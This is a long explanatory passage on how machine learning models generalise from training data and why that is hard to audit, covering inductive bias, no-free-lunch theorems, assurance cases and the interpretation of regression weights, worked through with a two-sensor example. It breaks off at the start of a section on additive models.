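# How machine learning models generalise from training data, and why the process is hard to audit

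## Learning from examples and the demands of a safety audit

Machine learning programs learn their behaviour from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, medical image readers, chatbots and the perception systems of driverless cars all work this way. These programs are useful only if they generalise, meaning that they perform well on cases that were not in the training data. A spam filter, for example, has to sort messages that its makers have not already sorted.

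Safety engineering also requires that, before people rely on a braking system or a reactor's shutdown logic, someone give reasons for believing that it will behave acceptably, including in conditions that nobody has yet observed. For conventional software, an engineer can find those reasons by reading the requirements and the code and working out whether the code meets the requirements. A learned program has code too, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers that came out of a training run. This raises the questions of how such a program extends its examples to new cases, and how far anyone can check that extension before relying on it.

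### Supervised learning

Much of the theory of generalisation concerns supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with its correct output. For example, the input might be a description of a mushroom and the output the label "edible" or "poisonous". A feature is a property of the input that the program's output depends on, such as the colour of the cap. Designers supply some features by hand, while others develop during training from raw data such as pixels.

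A hypothesis is one candidate rule from inputs to outputs. Designers usually fix a family of hypotheses in advance by choosing a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters (in many models, "weights"), so that each setting of the parameters is one hypothesis. Training is a search for a good setting. What counts as good depends on a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong an answer is. Under squared loss, an answer of 5 where the correct output is 6 costs 1, and an answer of 3 costs 9. The training error of a hypothesis f is its average loss over the n training pairs (x, y):

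training error = (1/n) · Σ L(f(x), y)

Users care about the average loss on new cases. Nobody can compute this directly, because it would require knowing every case that could occur and how often each one does. Learning theory usually handles this by assuming that all cases, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed source. Then, by the law of large numbers, a fixed hypothesis's average loss on sampled cases approaches its average loss over the source as the number of samples grows.

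Training error is still a poor estimate of error on new cases, because it comes from the same examples that guided the choice of hypothesis. A learner that stored every example and answered at random everywhere else would have zero training error but be useless on new cases. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on new cases from the same source and error on the training data. To estimate error on new cases, developers set aside some of the data before training, as a held-out test set, and measure the loss on it once the parameters are final. If a model makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 held-out cases, its estimated error rate is 2%, with a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point. That estimate applies to cases from the same source. If the cases met in use come from a different source than the training data, which is called distribution shift, the held-out set gives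 no direct evidence about the model's performance on them.

### Deduction and induction

If the premises of a deductive argument are true, its conclusion must also be true. For example, if every pressure vessel in a plant has a relief valve, and vessel 7 is a pressure vessel in that plant, then vessel 7 has a relief valve. An inductive argument goes beyond its evidence, so its conclusion can be false even when the evidence is true. If 400 relief valves have opened at their rated pressure, an engineer may reasonably expect the next one to do so, but it might not. More observations of this kind strengthen the argument but do not make it deductive.

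Machine learning models "work inductively by learning general concepts from sampled training data", according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). This induction happens during training, when the model's parameters are set from the examples. The trained model then calculates its outputs by ordinary arithmetic, which anyone with enough patience could repeat. An auditor who has confirmed every multiplication has still not checked the inductive step from examples to parameters.

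A small example shows how much room the passage leaves. A machine has two sensors that measure the same quantity, and its correct output is twice that quantity. The model is

output = w1·x1 + w2·x2

where x1 and x2 are the two readings and w1 and w2 are the parameters. Throughout training both sensors work, and they give identical readings. Write x for the shared reading. The model's output is then (w1 + w2)·x, the correct output is 2x, and the squared loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)²·x². Every pair with w1 + w2 = 2 therefore has a training error of exactly zero. Infinitely many pairs qualify, among them (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (5, −3). A held-out test set from the same period contains identical readings as well, so all of these pairs pass it without a mistake.

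In service the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the first reads 3. The correct output is still 6.

| Pair (w1, w2) | Both sensors read 3 | First reads 3, second reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 |

With the second sensor at 0, the output is 3·w1, so for any number there is a pair that fits the training data perfectly and produces that number. The pair (2, 0) gives the right answer only because the second sensor is the one that broke. If the first sensor had broken instead, (0, 2) would have been right and (2, 0) would have produced 0. No pair gives the right answer in both cases, because w1 and w2 would both have to be 2, and their sum would then be 4, which does not fit the training data.

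### Assurance, specifications and audit by explicit reasoning

Engineers use the word "assurance" for the reasons that justify relying on a system. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from three international standards bodies, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be met. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within given limits under given conditions. The confidence can be that the specification matches what people need, that the system as built and operated matches the specification, or both. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a definition for AI systems that limits the claim to a system operating "within its defined scope" but extends it over the system's whole life. In the two-sensor case, somebody has to decide whether a broken sensor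 falls within that scope and record the decision.

A specification is a statement of what a system must do that covers cases not yet seen. The computer scientists Zave and Jackson separated it from two things that people easily confuse with it, and *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies their scheme to machine learning. Requirements (R) are what stakeholders want to hold in the world. Domain properties (D) are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The specification (S) prescribes the machine's own behaviour. The relation to establish is

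D, S ⊨ R

which means that whenever the domain properties hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements hold too. If D is incomplete or false, the requirements can fail although the machine does exactly what its specification prescribes.

Suppose a programmer, with no training data at all, had to write the rule for the two-sensor machine:

- R: the output is twice the measured quantity, even if one sensor has failed.
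- D: the quantity is never negative, at most one sensor fails at a time, and a failed sensor reads 0.
- S: take the larger of the two readings and double it.

An auditor can check this in a few lines. Let v be the true quantity. If both sensors work, both read v, so the larger reading is v. If one has failed, the readings are v and 0, and since v is not negative, the larger is again v. Either way the output is 2v, as R requires. The argument covers every possible value of v, including values no one has tried. Its weak point is also easy to see, because a sensor that fails by sticking at its maximum reading violates D, and the conclusion no longer follows. This is an audit by explicit reasoning, which checks a system by following stated steps from its requirements to its behaviour.

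Some AI systems can be audited in the same way. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes logic-based programs whose knowledge consists of written statements, each with a precise meaning, which an inspector can check for inconsistencies. It contrasts them with neural networks, whose numerical weights give an inspector little explicit information about why the network produced a given result. That contrast is the starting point of an argument that no one can audit learned behaviour by explicit reasoning at all. The essay is more cautious, and leaves open whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would still be more transparent than a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes.

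Real requirements are seldom stated as neatly as R above. For computer systems that control physical equipment, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds them scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken human expectations. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the operating mode and the uncertainty in the measurements. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap", and lists the complexity of the environment as one of its causes. A camera delivers pixel values, none of which individually identifies a pedestrian.

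Developers often turn to learning because they can collect examples of pedestrians but cannot write a rule for recognising them. The dataset then serves as an implicit specification, which may be less complete than its collectors think. The two-sensor data, for example, specify that the output is double the reading when the sensors agree, but don't specify any output for when they disagree.

According to the same paper, a complete safety claim about a learned model, if one could be written, would state that for every input satisfying a set of assumptions A, the model's output satisfies a set of guarantees G. A guarantee might be that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. Realistic models always retain some errors, so the paper relaxes the condition to a probability. Among inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in use, the guarantee must hold often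 enough to meet an agreed acceptance criterion. This version is more attainable, but it depends on knowing how often each kind of input occurs, which no one can characterise perfectly for something like city traffic.

### Assurance cases

Claims of this sort are usually made in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the claim concerns safety, engineers also call it a safety case. Its history is largely British. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) recounts that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal of safe activity without prescribing how to reach it, so operators needed a way to show that they had. After the Piper Alpha oil platform accident killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks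 as far as was reasonably practicable.

An assurance case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and evidence supporting the lowest subclaims. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through part of a case in which random testing is meant to show that a system is reliable. The claim that the test process is sound rests on three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the software under test is the software that will run, and the test oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome is correct) is sound. Even if all three are true, the parent claim does not strictly follow, because something else could have spoiled the tests. To make the step deductive, the engineers need a further claim, with its own evidence, that these three conditions cover all the threats to the tests.

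In current practice, many steps in an assurance case are inductive, meaning that the subclaims support the parent claim but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Traditional assurance, like machine learning, relies on induction wherever it uses test results or operating records as evidence. Reviewers can challenge each inductive step in an assurance case, but when a model is trained, the comparable step happens inside an optimisation procedure.

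The same authors have a test for whether a piece of evidence deserves a place in the tree. It must discriminate between the claim and the claim's negation. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure of weight that they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Their illustration is a test oracle that engineers validated against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old validation is no more likely under a sound oracle than under an unsound one as far as the changed requirements go, and its weight is zero. They mostly recommend rough judgements of high, medium and low over actual numbers.

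In the two-sensor example, suppose the claim is that the model's output stays correct when the second sensor fails, and the evidence is a perfect score on the held-out test set. Every pair that fits the training data gets that score, whether or not the claim is true of it, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. The perfect score is therefore no evidence about what happens when a sensor fails, though it is good evidence about performance while both sensors work.

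### Three families of learner

Regression models predict a number or a probability from a weighted combination of features. The two-sensor formula is a regression model with two features. Training chooses the weights that make the loss smallest. It often includes regularisation, a penalty added to the loss that favours some hypotheses over others, such as those with small weights.

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every hypothesis. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior. Predictions usually average over the hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner can use many pairs (w1, w2) at once.

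Neural networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed, usually nonlinear, function. Large networks have billions of weights, which typically start at random values and change in many small steps, each intended to lower the loss. This process produces the features in the middle layers without a designer choosing each one.

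All three can fit the two-sensor data perfectly. When the second sensor fails, the machine may output 6, 3, 0 or some other number, depending on the learner's inductive bias. This bias is whatever leads the learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

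## Inductive bias and why every learner needs one

The standard definition of inductive bias, from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980, is any basis for choosing between hypotheses other than their fit to the training examples. That basis may be a designer's choice or a side effect of the training procedure.

The word "bias" has two other common meanings in this field. Statistical bias is the difference between the correct value and a learner's average prediction over many possible training sets. In the two-sensor machine, a learner that always settles on the weights (1, 1) has a strong inductive bias. However, it has no statistical bias while both sensors work, because its output is always right. Social bias is unfair treatment of a group of people, as when a credit model rates applicants from one district below equally reliable applicants from elsewhere. An inductive bias need not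 be unfair or mistaken, and a learner without one could not generalise.

### Hard and soft bias

A hard bias excludes some hypotheses whatever the training data. For example, the formula w1·x1 + w2·x2 cannot express "double the larger reading" with any weights, so this learner could never reach the hand-written rule that coped with the failure of either sensor. A soft bias keeps every hypothesis available but prefers some to others, and suitable data can overrule it. For example, a learner that prefers a small sum of squared weights will favour (1, 1), with a sum of 2, over (2, 0), with a sum of 4.

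If the hard bias is too narrow, the learner may underfit, which means no available hypothesis does well even on the training data. A very wide class with a soft preference avoids this, but unless the preference happens to suit the problem, the learner may overfit, doing well on the training data and much worse on new cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude that theory seems able to rule out either failure but not both at once.

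### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner can generalise from data alone, without some bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer first published in the 1990s, show why. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short version that needs only counting.

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are kⁿ functions in total. The learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function that fits these observations has no freedom at those m inputs and complete freedom at the other n − m, so the number of functions that fit is

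k^(n−m)

Now take any unseen input x′ and any output y′. Functions that fit the data and also give y′ at x′ have one fewer free choice, so there are

k^(n−m−1)

of them. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1/k, and the result is the same for every y′. Whatever the learner predicts at x′, it is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data, which is the success rate of a blind guess. The learner's method makes no difference as long as it uses only the training data, because all of these functions would have produced the same training data.

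Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate why a learner needs an inductive bias. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds has two left, and each of those could be tasty or not, which gives four possible outcomes. Any pair of predictions is entirely right in one outcome, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, whether the learner continues the pattern so far or always predicts the opposite.

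A held-out test set does not enable a learner with no inductive bias to generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who draws random functions that fit the training data and tests each on held-out cases until one passes. That function is right on the held-out cases because it was selected for that, but its outputs on all other unseen inputs are still random. A Bayesian learner who starts by giving every function the same probability does no better, because after training it still gives each of the k possible outputs probability 1/k at every unseen input.

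### An example with 19 values

Ebtekar and colleagues also work through a case in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the output for 0. The other 16 inputs could each map to any of the 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit these observations. Each of the 19 possible answers for 0 comes from exactly 19¹⁵ of those functions.

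Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. Another function that fits is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where all arithmetic is modulo 19, meaning that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. At each of the observed inputs one of the brackets is zero, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9.

Learning theory favours small classes of hypotheses, because a hypothesis from a small class tends to do about as well on new cases as on the training data. This doesn't rule out f₂, even though it is a cubic and cubics are very flexible, because f₂ also belongs to a small class, the functions that start with x³ − 4x² and have only their last two coefficients free.

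| Hypothesis class (modulo 19) | Size | Members that fit | Prediction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |
| a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀ | 130,321 | 19 | each value from 0 to 18, once |

Multiplying the added term in f₂ by each whole number from 2 to 18 produces the other members of the last row, and each also belongs to a class of 361. Every possible answer therefore has a small class that supports it, so preferring small classes does not settle the prediction.

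The class containing f₂ looks contrived, and in this case it was built from the observations, so it was bound to match them. If someone fixes either class of 361 in advance, it can match only 361 of the 6,859 possible sets of three outputs, or one in 19, so a match is mild evidence in its favour. This reasoning doesn't determine which class to fix in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, without an existing preference for straight lines, the two cases are formally symmetric. The first class does well and the second badly if f₁ is the truth, and the reverse holds if f₂ is. A low polynomial degree isn't a safe choice in general either. For example, rounding a number down to the nearest ten is easy to describe, but a straight line fits it badly.

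### Learning the bias from past problems

Choosing a straight line because straight lines have worked on many earlier problems is itself an inductive inference, from past problems to the next one. The counting proof therefore applies to that choice as well.

Even if each past problem revealed its function completely, the learner would still need a bias to predict the next one. The kⁿ possible functions can be numbered, so the history of problems is itself a function, from a problem's position in the sequence to the number of its function. Predicting the value at position m + 1 from the first m values is the original task with kⁿ possible answers instead of k. Among all the histories that match the first m problems, each of the kⁿ functions comes next equally often. An assumption about how problems resemble one another would favour some functions over others, but that assumption is itself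 a bias, about sequences of problems rather than a single problem.

Evolution also needs an inductive bias to produce generalisation. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 values. Each day the creatures receive one input, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 survives a fourth day with a new input. Selection leads to generalisation only if the starting population already favoured suitable functions. In real biology it presumably did, because molecules form simple computing circuits more readily than complicated ones.

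### Grue and the language of description

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

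Like f₁ and f₂, these two hypotheses have identical training error, and the preference for "green" is an inductive bias. The example also shows that "continue the pattern" is an incomplete instruction, because the data contain many patterns and someone has to decide which to continue.

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language used to define them. People usually defend "green" as simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, and preferring the simpler of two rules that fit equally well is a form of Occam's razor. But a language could have "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker of that language would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

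Formal measures of simplicity also depend on the choice of language. Researchers often measure a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest description, but Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that for any rule that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex. A suitable language can even turn any set of preferences into a simplicity ranking. If a learner gives one rule probability 1/8 and another probability 1/1,024, a code can give the first a 3-bit name and the second a 10-bit name, so that the most probable rules have the shortest descriptions by construction. "Prefer the simpler rule" is therefore a definite instruction only once someone has specified the language, and that choice is part of the bias.

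### Justification relative to a model

Wolpert concluded from his theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, choosing the method that does best on held-out data has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average gives equal weight to every possible function. Earlier critics had pointed out that this amounts to assuming a universe in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replied that users of an algorithm have to show that the real world is more favourable than that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must first justify the equal weights, and that he never did.

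For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This shows that every such algorithm has a bias, without assigning weights to the situations or implying that all such algorithms are equally good.

Their main proposal is that many standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data, where "model" means the class of hypotheses or the prior that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, takes a class and returns the member with the fewest errors on the training data. If the cases are independent draws from one source and the class is not too rich, enough data will bring the result close to the best member of the class, whereas choosing the member with the most training errors will bring it close to the worst. This gives a provable reason to prefer the usual method, whichever class the user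 supplies.

However, the reason is relative to the class. If every line predicts badly, the best line does too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that someone still has to justify the model, and that this soon raises the general philosophical problem of justifying induction, which lies outside machine learning. They add that deep learning is a harder case for their account, because it is disputed whether its method and model can be separated cleanly.

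### Occam's razor for classes of hypotheses

Sterkenburg's paper on Occam's razor uses the same idea to defend a limited preference for simplicity. The defence applies to classes of hypotheses, not to single rules. A class counts as simple if its members can match few of the possible patterns of labels in the data. This measure does not depend on the notation used for the hypotheses, and it can differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but for any number n there is a set of n points on which they can match every pattern of labels.

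A learner that chooses from a simpler class of hypotheses has a stronger guarantee of finding one close to the best in that class. This gives people a reason to express what they already know in as simple a class as they can. Their knowledge limits how far they can simplify the class, and the simplest class, which contains only one hypothesis, leaves nothing to learn.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had objected that such guarantees hold for any small class chosen in advance but don't help in choosing one. Sterkenburg agrees. In the 19-value example, his argument gives a reason to prefer either class of 361 to the full set of cubics, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0 and 9, which requires knowledge of the problem.

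### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 goes furthest towards a bias that would suit every problem. His learner treats every computer program as a hypothesis about a sequence of symbols. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. The learner predicts by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as symbols arrive. (Bayesian learners can also favour simpler hypotheses in other ways.)

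The appeal of the proposal rests on a short proof. Let a predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened lose log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose some program has weight w and gave the whole observed sequence probability P. The weighted average includes that program's contribution, so it gave the sequence a probability of at least w·P. Its loss is therefore at most

log₂(1/P) + log₂(1/w)

The total loss of Solomonoff's learner is at most any given program's own loss plus about the length of that program in bits. Compared with any 1,000-bit program, the learner therefore loses at most about 1,000 extra bits in total, however long the sequence becomes.

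No computer can carry out this method, because no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next symbol. Computable substitutes lose the guarantee, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step, while a different program can predict the sequence perfectly by repeating the construction.

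The language problem also returns, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the guarantee only by a constant, but the constant can be larger than the amount of data anyone has. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by replacing simplicity with accessibility. Their version of the learner favours short programs that can use any information the learner can access, including existing languages, software and datasets. They prove that another predictor can substantially beat this learner only if its code contains information about the data that the learner could not access. This gives them a reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. An ordinary program could settle on f₁ after seeing only that 4 goes to 4, but it could settle on f₂ before seeing all three observations only if equivalent information had been written into it. They claim that no realistic alternative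 would predict much better than this learner, but not that its predictions will be accurate.

Critics doubt that any of this helps with real systems. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's learner if one picks a suitable programming language, so calling a real system an approximation explains little. Every approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Arguments for one approximation over another then look much like ordinary arguments for a particular bias. The accessibility version gives a principled way to choose the language, but it still assumes unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the biases of practical neural networks extend to favouring short programs in general. An auditor therefore cannot use this theory to guarantee anything about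 a particular trained model.

### Consequences for an auditor

Any claim about how a model will behave on unseen cases rests on a bias, meaning an assumption that the data did not supply. An engineer who expects the next relief valve to open because 400 others did also relies on such an assumption, so the need for a bias does not by itself make learned systems less trustworthy than other systems whose assurance relies on testing. But an auditor can find and question the assumptions more easily in some systems than in others. In the hand-written rule for the two sensors, the assumption that a failed sensor reads 0 was a line in the list of domain properties, whereas in a learned model the corresponding assumptions lie in the choice of formula, the penalties and the training procedure.

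An auditor can ask developers which hypotheses they excluded, which ones training favours, and why those choices suit the intended use. The developers of a small regression model may have good answers. Sterkenburg notes in his paper on Occam's razor that deep learning developers largely use trial and error to choose among designs whose inductive biases they understand poorly. They justify the result mainly by its performance on held-out data.

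Good performance on a test is evidence that a model generalises if the developers fixed the model before the test. The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict this, because if all functions were equally likely, a model fixed beforehand would almost never do well on a large test. But extending the result to later cases assumes that they come from the same source as the test cases. Justifying that assumption requires knowledge of the conditions in which people will use the system, such as how often its sensors fail and whether its surroundings are likely to change.

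## Regression models and what their coefficients reveal

In a regression model, most of the inductive bias is written down in two places, the formula for the output and the quantity that training minimises. A linear model with p features computes

output = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wp·xp

usually with a constant added. This formula is a hard bias, because it excludes every rule in which a feature's effect bends or depends on another feature. Three standard methods of choosing the weights differ in what they minimise:

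- Least squares: Σ (y − output)²
- Ridge: Σ (y − output)² + λ·Σ wj²
- Lasso: Σ (y − output)² + λ·Σ |wj|

The sum of squared errors runs over the training examples, and the penalty runs over the weights. The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts.

Least squares gives the same score to any sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. Ridge adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, which pushes them towards smaller values. It also spreads weight across similar features, because squaring penalises one large weight more than two half its size. Lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1·λ under lasso but only 0.01·λ under ridge, so lasso often sets small weights to exactly zero and uses fewer features.

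### The two-sensor machine

In the two-sensor example, every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 2 fits the training data perfectly, so least squares does not determine the weights. Statistical packages use different rules to choose a pair. According to the documentation for NumPy, a numerical library for Python, its least-squares routine returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (1, 1). *Models of Less than Full Rank*, from an older manual for the SAS package, describes a procedure that gives zero weight to any feature that depends linearly on earlier ones, which produces (2, 0), or (0, 2) if the second sensor is listed first.

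R also drops the redundant column by default but reports its coefficient as missing, as sample output in the mailing-list thread *vcov and survival* shows. The R Project's documentation describes a setting that makes it stop with an error instead. Functions within one package can also differ. In MATLAB, "regress" sets redundant weights to zero, while "pinv" gives the smallest-norm solution, according to a forum answer in *multiple linear regression warning x is rank deficient to within machine precision*.

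Ridge settles the question by formula. Let S be the sum of the squared readings in the training data. Ridge minimises

S·(w1 + w2 − 2)² + λ·(w1² + w2²)

and setting both derivatives to zero gives w1 = w2 = 2S/(2S + λ). With S = 100 and λ = 1, each weight is 0.995.

Lasso rules out some pairs of weights but leaves many tied. Its penalty is 8λ for the pair (5, −3) and 2λ for (2, 0), but it is also 2λ for (1, 1) and every other non-negative split of the same total. The best total is 2 − λ/(2S), or 1.995 with the same numbers. A common type of solver starts with both weights at zero and adjusts one at a time, so it would give the whole 1.995 to whichever sensor it adjusted first.

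| Method | Weights | Both sensors read 3 | First reads 3, second reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, NumPy | (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Least squares, SAS | (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Ridge | (0.995, 0.995) | 5.97 | 2.985 |
| Lasso | any non-negative pair with sum 1.995 | 5.985 | between 0 and 5.985 |

If an engineer refitted the least-squares model in NumPy instead of SAS, with the same data and the same stated method, its output after a sensor failure would change from 6 to 3. Even for a model this small, an auditor therefore needs to know which software fitted it and the order of the columns.

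### Flexible formulas and extrapolation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible formula with a soft bias over a restricted formula. His running example is a polynomial, w0 + w1·x + w2·x² + … + wJ·x^J, with the loss

data fit + Σ γ^j·wj², where γ > 1

The penalty on a weight of a given size is multiplied by γ with each successive power of x, so training uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to a quadratic and to an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. The penalised version did as well as the others or better on three problems, at every size of training set. A 150th-order version can follow a simple trend but can also fit pure noise perfectly.

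For data on a straight line, Wilson describes the straight line as the fit with the lowest penalty. With very few data points this is only approximately true, and the difference matters outside the range of the data. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model is a cubic. Every cubic through these points has the form

x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for some number c. The added term is zero at all three points and smaller than 0.39·|c| everywhere between 0 and 2, but at x = 10 it equals 720·c. A slightly bent curve can cost less than the straight line because it needs a smaller weight on x. If the penalty is light enough that the curve still passes through the points, the cheapest cubic has c = −2/(4 + 9γ + γ²).

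| γ | Largest distance from the straight line between 0 and 2 | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | −45.4 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 | 9.9 |

Held-out cases between 0 and 2 would hardly distinguish these three models, although their outputs at 10 differ by up to 55. A fourth training point on the line would determine a cubic completely, but not a polynomial of higher degree. An auditor who has the formula and the value of γ can at least calculate the model's outputs outside the training range before anyone relies on them.

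### Weights on correlated features

A weight in a linear model is the change in output when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Correlations between features make the weight an unreliable measure of how that feature relates to the quantity the model predicts, though readers often use it that way.

For two features, rescaled to have the same spread as the target, *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the least-squares weight on the first as

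w1 = (r1 − r12·r2) / (1 − r12²)

where r1 and r2 are the features' correlations with the target and r12 is their correlation with each other. Swapping r1 and r2 gives w2. If r1 = 0.3, r2 = 0.6 and r12 = 0.8, then w1 is −0.5, although the first feature tends to rise with the target. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model of New York apartment prices with a negative weight on the total number of rooms. The weight compensated for that feature's correlation with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and does not mean that buyers pay less for an extra room.

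When r12 is 1, as with the two working sensors, the denominator is zero and the weights are undetermined. When r12 is close to 1, the weights are unstable. For example, if r12 is 0.99 and the other two correlations are both 0.70, each weight is 0.35. If r1 rises to 0.71, which could easily happen in a new sample of patients or apartments, the weights become 0.85 and −0.15.

Lasso's selection of features can be just as unstable. Suppose the second sensor reads 1% too high throughout training. A slightly smaller weight on that sensor then produces the same predictions, so lasso with a light penalty gives weights of about (0, 1.98). If the first sensor reads high instead, lasso gives (1.98, 0). Ridge's weights barely change, at about 0.99 and 1.00 in either case. Developers often rescale features to a common spread, which removes this cause, but then noise in the readings can determine which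 feature lasso selects. A feature's absence from a lasso model is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

### Suppressor variables

The same formula can give a nonzero weight to a feature that has no correlation with the target. If r2 = 0, then w2 = −r12·r1/(1 − r12²), which is not zero as long as the first feature correlates with both the target and the second feature. Statisticians call the second feature a suppressor variable, and it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in the first.

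Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use brain recordings to show how a linear model's weights can mislead. In their first example, one channel picks up a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x1 = s + d. Another picks up only the disturbance, so x2 = d. The best linear model subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers s exactly. A reader who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly locate the signal in both channels. In a second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Adding it raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92, although its own correlation is only 0.04. The researchers warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

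Their remedy for linear models is to calculate the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In both examples, this covariance is zero for the uninformative channel. The calculation requires data as well as weights, because the weights alone cannot show whether a feature supplies information or removes noise.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Similarly, a non-zero weight on sex or race in a hiring model could mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues accept that simple models make some interpretations easier, for instance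 by reducing the number of features to investigate.

The weights (1, −1) are misleading only as a description of the brain. They show an auditor that if the heartbeat channel fails and reads 0, the whole disturbance d passes into the output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret, which is too strong for an auditor asking about the model's behaviour.

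### Asthma and pneumonia

Additive models keep much of this readability while allowing curves. They have the form

g(expected output) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

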